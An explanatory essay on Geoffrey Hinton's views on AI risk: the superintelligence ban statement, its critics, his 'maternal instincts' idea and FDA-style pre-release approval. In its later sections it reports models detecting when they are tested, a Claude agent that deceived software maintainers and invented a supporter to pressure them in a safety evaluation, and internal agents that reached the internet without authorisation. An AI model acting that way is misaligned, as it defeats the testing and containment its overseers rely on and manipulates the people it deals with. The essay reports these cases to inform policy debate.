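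More than 1,500 people had signed the call when BetaKit published *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. By the end of the month almost 65,000 had signed, including eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at the leading AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The count was 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so nearly all the signatures came in the first ten days.

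The institute also published a poll of American adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who wants regulation may still want their country to build superintelligence first.

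Hinton seems to have signed without comment. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes more than a dozen people, including Bengio, Russell and the actor Stephen Fry, but not him. BetaKit's report also quotes Bengio but not Hinton.

### Whether the signature fits the doubt

A person can want a ban without expecting one, as many supporters of nuclear disarmament do. Hinton's remarks fit this pattern. In May 2023, he said that stopping might be rational but was unlikely. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told Australian radio it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them, which is close to the first condition in the statement he signed.

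His Senate testimony is more ambiguous. "I don't believe in slowing it down" sounds like disapproval of a slowdown, but the reason he gave was that slowing down is impossible. The good uses of AI explain why people won't give it up, but they are also a reason not to want people to give it up, and Hinton didn't distinguish between these two points.

Separating superintelligence from the rest of AI would remove most of this difficulty. Hardin's release presents the prohibition as an alternative to slowing AI down, in which companies would keep building controllable tools for health, energy and education. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A program that reads scans or teaches algebra doesn't have to outperform everyone at everything, so Hinton could oppose superintelligence and still support AI that provides nearly all the benefits he listed for the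 senators.

But Hinton hasn't drawn this distinction when explaining why AI development won't stop, and some of his remarks conflict with it. Three months before he signed, he told Dearlove that there was no chance of stopping AI and that "the only hope" was to work out how to develop a benevolent superintelligent AI. He was evidently expecting superintelligence. The distinction is also hard to apply, since companies often improve their medical and teaching tools by making general-purpose models more capable, which brings superintelligence closer.

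He may have signed to influence the public. He told the senators that politicians stood up to the energy companies on climate change only after voters understood the problem, and that he now sees his job as educating people about AI so that they will push back against the technology companies too. A statement that both Bannon and Rice signed suits that purpose. This inference is the most plausible explanation of his signature, but Hinton has not given it as his reason.

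In 2024 Hinton said that slowing down was not the main point, but the call he later signed makes delay the central policy. The prohibition would last until scientists agree on safety, with no end date, so in that respect it is more ambitious than the six-month pause he thought unrealistic. It would burden companies less in the short term, because none of them would have to withdraw a product. He probably came to value delay more than he did in 2024, though he may have signed something he thought beside the point.

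### Objections from both directions

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out and disputes his objections, which are mostly about enforcement. Ball argued that only a global body with essentially unchecked power could impose the prohibition, and that such a body would itself be dangerous. He also couldn't see how researchers would show that superintelligence was safe if nobody could work on it. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply been that people should never build it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called it a "Stop AI" letter.

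The statement is vague. Its preamble refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's release uses "most", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". A regulator would have to choose one of these definitions and then find a test that could detect such a system before a company had finished building it. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, in a field where Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely.

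Defenders replied that details can come later. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people should establish that they share a goal before designing policies to reach it. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. He is right, because factory inspectors can find a child at work, while nobody has yet shown what an inspector would look for in a data centre. Tegmark's example justifies making the demand but does not answer Ball's doubts about enforcement.

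Other critics think Hinton gives up too easily. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, said that China's president had personally asked for an agreement with the United States to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. Harris took this as proof that rivals can agree once both recognise that their survival is at stake. This is limited evidence, because neither country gave up much. Tessari L'Allié wants Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign when a crisis leaves them no choice. Even Duvenaud, whose account of the race is as bleak as Hinton's, told the senators that the only options were to work towards global bodies that could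 limit AI development.

If they are right, Hinton's pessimism does some harm. In the game, each side is more likely to hold back if it thinks the other will, so a Nobel laureate who tells both that there is no chance of stopping gives each a reason to race. The declared purpose of the statement he signed is to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose the rush. One interview will hardly decide what Beijing or Washington does, but Hinton's forecast and his signature work against each other. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race. Aguirre (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's response, *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

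The most practical dispute is about monitoring. Hinton assumes that inspectors would have to see what is on a rival's servers. But they might learn enough by counting the servers, since training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and Hinton told the senators that chips and energy are now the main limits on AI. This would not catch everything. Tessari L'Allié said that models whose weights anyone can download were only three to six months behind the best, and Hinton has compared releasing such weights to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who also refused to sign the 2023 letter, has pointed out that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, until a programmer at home had the power of a data centre. Counting chips could therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and the delay would be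 worth most if researchers used it to learn how to control it.

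## What he asks for: safety research, machines that care about people, and proof of safety (to December 2026)

Hinton doubts that anyone will stop AI, so most of his demands aim to make it safer as it develops. In 2024 he asked mainly for research. By the end of 2026 he also wanted companies to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, and he had signed two documents that would restrict what they do before that point.

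### Research, and the computing power to do it

On 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton told a press conference that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety. He added that governments "should force large companies to provide the computational facilities they need", according to the University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024).

Safety researchers need this help because experiments on the most capable models take more computing power than a university can afford. Hinton told the Canadian senators in February 2026 about a student who left the Vector Institute in Toronto, where he could have 100 specialised processors, to work for Elon Musk, where he could have 100,000. Companies don't reliably supply computing power for safety unless someone makes them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working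 on how to control superintelligence, led by Jan Leike and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, and Leike said it had struggled to get enough computing power.

Journalists often write that Hinton demands that companies spend a third of their computing power on safety. He did not name a share at the press conference or in the Senate, so the figure is best read as a rough indication of what he wants. Taken literally, his May 2023 call for "comparable resources" would mean about half.

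He told the senators that hardly anyone was researching the existential threat: "Maybe 1% of AI researchers are working on it, maybe less." This is a guess, and the true share depends on what counts. Much of the work that makes chatbots refuse dangerous requests is safety research in a broad sense, but Hinton doesn't think it will control anything more intelligent than people. He contrasted the problem with climate change, which people already know how to prevent, whereas nobody knows how to prevent an AI takeover. His warning that "we're toast" unless someone finds a solution before AI surpasses people was part of an argument for funding the search. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports that he was still giving the warning in November 2026. He was in Dublin to brief the European Union's leaders at their first AI summit, according to *EU leaders meet in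 Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Machines that care about people

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building something like "maternal instincts" into AI as a solution. He said that technology companies hoped to keep AI submissive, and that this would fail because something much more intelligent than people would find ways around any restraint. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The baby can't overpower or outwit her, but evolution has made her care about it, so she finds its crying hard to bear.

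A submissive system is safe only while its restraints hold, so its builders have to anticipate every way around them. A system that cared about people would have no reason to look for a way around them. It might still seek control as a subgoal, but it would use that control for people's benefit. Hinton also argued that this maternal instinct would last, since a mother who could switch hers off wouldn't want to, for fear that her baby might die.

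That last argument can also count against him. If a caring system would protect its own goals, so would a system whose idea of care was slightly wrong. That second system would be very hard to correct, whereas an obedient machine would at least let people try again.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection used to train AlexNet, told CNN at the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. LeCun replied that he had argued for years that engineers should hard-wire an AI's objectives and guardrails, and that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of this. LeCun's two main guardrails were empathy, which Hinton also wanted, and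 submission to humans, which Hinton had rejected.

Li identifies a real drawback of Hinton's plan. Even if it worked perfectly, people would be safe without being in charge, just as a baby gets fed but doesn't decide where the family lives. It is therefore a plan for surviving a loss of control, which seems defeatist to anyone who thinks, as LeCun does, that engineers can keep control.

Hinton's later remarks partly answer LeCun. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he compared a person supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also warned that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. The same warning applies to maternal instincts, because a model that had learned to sound caring would please the people rating it, and they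 would need another way to find out whether it cared.

When a Canadian senator asked how a government might legislate for maternal instincts, Hinton said, "We don't even know if it is possible." Evolution produced maternal instincts through hormones and the shared genes of parent and child, and a language model has neither. In his September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Hinton said that if a more intelligent AI's main concern were human well-being, "then maybe we're safer", according to Ma. He also told the senators that Yoshua Bengio had a quite different idea and that the field needed many separate efforts. Bengio is trying to build a system that makes predictions and explains them but has no goals of its own.

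### Proof of safety before release

While researchers look for a solution, Hinton wants governments to regulate. His first proposals were modest. He described himself to the Canadian senators as "a complete amateur at policy" and asked that companies test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results. The tests would check, for example, whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves and how easily a user can trick it into giving instructions for a bomb. Good results on such tests would provide little evidence about the risk of a takeover. Hinton thought Canada, Europe and South Korea could together force American companies to comply, because the companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere.

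On September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private one-hour briefing on AI for US senators from both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed three speakers: Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. No AI company was due to speak. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

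He told The Atlantic that the senators were impressed by a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which doesn't let a company sell a new drug until the company has shown that the drug is safe. A regulator could treat AI the same way. Hinton seems to have picked up this idea at the briefing. According to Huxiu, he endorsed it in an interview on 6 October and said that the meeting had left him slightly more optimistic about politicians, though those who came were already worried about AI. Pre-release approval goes well beyond what he asked for in February. A company that only has to publish its test results can release a model that did badly, whereas under an approval rule it would have to convince the regulator first.

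Hinton says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He told The Atlantic that the purpose of regulation is not to stop people from developing things or getting rich. He also wants the government to have independent evaluators who test the models, and this is his main disagreement with the heads of the AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of improvement. In Wood's summary, the essay proposes three steps: Anthropic would give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety benchmarks and limits on how fast capabilities advance, and democracies would then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Other leading companies backed the call. Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible, but told The Atlantic that a company-led slowdown, though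 better than nothing, was not enough.

Hinton is right that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with an earlier one that February. But Amodei conceded that the second step would need help from governments, including exemptions from competition law, so the two men agree more than Hinton's verdict suggests. In a Channel 4 News interview published on 20 November, Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning about its own technology, according to Kennedy. He also warned that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming.

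The history of medicines suggests that such a disaster might finally produce the law. Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, a year after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. Hinton wants AI regulation before a disaster because, as he told The Guardian in October, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (Constantin quotes the interview).

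Proving that an AI system is safe would be harder than proving it for a drug. Suppose that a model passes n independent tests without a failure, and let p be its true failure rate. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tests can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates higher than that:

highest failure rate consistent with the tests ≈ 3 / n

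After 100,000 tests without a failure, the model might still fail three times in 100,000, or 30,000 times in a billion conversations. That estimate assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Hinton told the Canadian senators that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, which he called the "Volkswagen effect". He said that with a model, engineers can freeze the weights and measure its biases. Freezing the weights prevents learning during a test, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. A regulator would therefore need evidence about what happens inside a model as well as about its answers, which is another reason to fund the research Hinton wants.

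### Dangers before release

A rule that applies only at release would miss some of the dangers that worry Hinton most. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were internal to OpenAI and reached the internet without authorisation. Approval at release would not have covered them. On the day of the Senate briefing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for independent examination of models before companies use them internally and before they release them.

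The comparison with medicines could extend to a company's use of its own models. An American drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to volunteers, and the agency can stop the trial. A similar rule for AI would require permission before a company let a new model run its computers or write its code. Even that might come too late, because a model can act during its own training and testing, unlike a drug, which does nothing until somebody takes it. At the Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, described a Claude agent's behavior in a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. When the maintainers of a piece of software stood in its way, the agent deceived them and invented a supporter to pressure them.

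Hinton put his name to a broader set of demands on 28 September. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper by more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. It could begin once AI systems do AI research, because a company can run many copies of them at once. That might add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands at its frontier, and they could then build better successors. AI has already started doing some of this research. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

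A simple illustration shows why this matters for approval. Suppose that a company takes T months to build one generation of AI, and that each new generation takes a fraction k of the time the last one took. The total time for any number of generations then stays below

T + kT + k²T + … = T / (1 − k)

If T is 12 months and k is a half, that limit is 24 months. The company finishes the first generation after 12 months, the second after 18 and the third after 21. If a regulator took ten months to review the first, about as long as the FDA allows for a standard new drug, it would approve that system in month 22. By then the company would already have a system two generations ahead in-house. Chip shortages and harder research problems would slow the process, and k might not stay below one. But an approval rule that covered only products could miss most of an explosion.

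The paper proposes measures that would apply earlier. It calls for auditors inside the companies and reports on how much of the research AI is doing. It also calls for safety requirements that companies must meet to continue development, a "speed limit on capabilities growth", isolated computers for AI research and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. It recommends international agreements to pace progress if necessary, with tools for checking compliance ready in advance. These tools would address the problem of monitoring rivals, which Hinton had treated as a reason for pessimism in 2025.

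On 13 October he and Bengio signed an open letter with about 400 scientists. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) connects the letter with growing concern about cyberattacks. According to Constantin, the signatories want a global organisation that would write containment standards for models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. Containment means keeping a model within the computers and permissions its developers have given it, so the standards would apply during testing and internal use.

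This request is narrower than the paper's, but it faces Hinton's own objection that governments only pretend to cooperate on cyberattacks. No government wants a model to break out and attack on its own, so their interests align on containment. They may still be reluctant to report failures, since doing so would show rivals what their models can do.

Any of these measures would need to come soon. Christiano told the Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risks in the next six to 12 months. If he is right, Hinton's one-year window for Congress may be too long, because a new regulator would also need time to hire experts and agree on tests.

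### The industry's case, and whether this is a slowdown

Companies and their allies object that strict rules would hold back innovation and help foreign competitors, above all in China. White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reports that at a conference in Washington on the day of Hinton's briefing, American policymakers and leading developers remained divided over how to improve safety without these effects. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed the warnings.

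Good evidence supports the case against approving AI the way regulators approve medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, with little sign that the drugs had improved. Patients can die waiting for a drug that a regulator has delayed, and they could die waiting for a medical AI too. A drug also has a fixed formula and a stated use, whereas companies update their AI models constantly and people use them for almost anything. Large companies can also afford a long approval process more easily than smaller rivals.

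The industry doesn't oppose all regulation. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules that month, though it based them on requirements it says it already meets. Meanwhile, a political fund financed by the company's president was spending money to oppose state regulation.

Hinton answers the argument that regulation would hurt innovation by comparing AI companies with oil companies, which say that environmental rules will reduce how much oil they can get. "That's true, but that doesn't mean you shouldn't have regulations," he told the Canadian senators. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks any loss of innovation is reason enough to reject regulation, but it leaves open how much loss is acceptable. Long delays are much easier to justify for the most capable models than for a program that teaches algebra, because a takeover would harm everyone,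 whereas a bad drug harms the people who take it. Making approval stricter for more capable models would meet much of Peltzman's criticism.

Hinton's demands would modestly delay most products but would restrict superintelligence much more. He says nobody knows how to control such a system, so no company could prove that one was safe, and an honest regulator would have to refuse it until that changed. In practice, this comes close to the conditional prohibition he endorsed in 2025. It differs from the bill that Sanders unveiled a week after the briefing, which would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

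The speed limit in the September paper is a slowdown by any definition, though Hinton was one of many authors and may not have cared equally about every item. In interviews, he has promoted approval before release far more often than a speed limit. But a company that couldn't sell a superintelligence might still build one and use it for its own research, and only the paper's requirements for continued development would prevent that.
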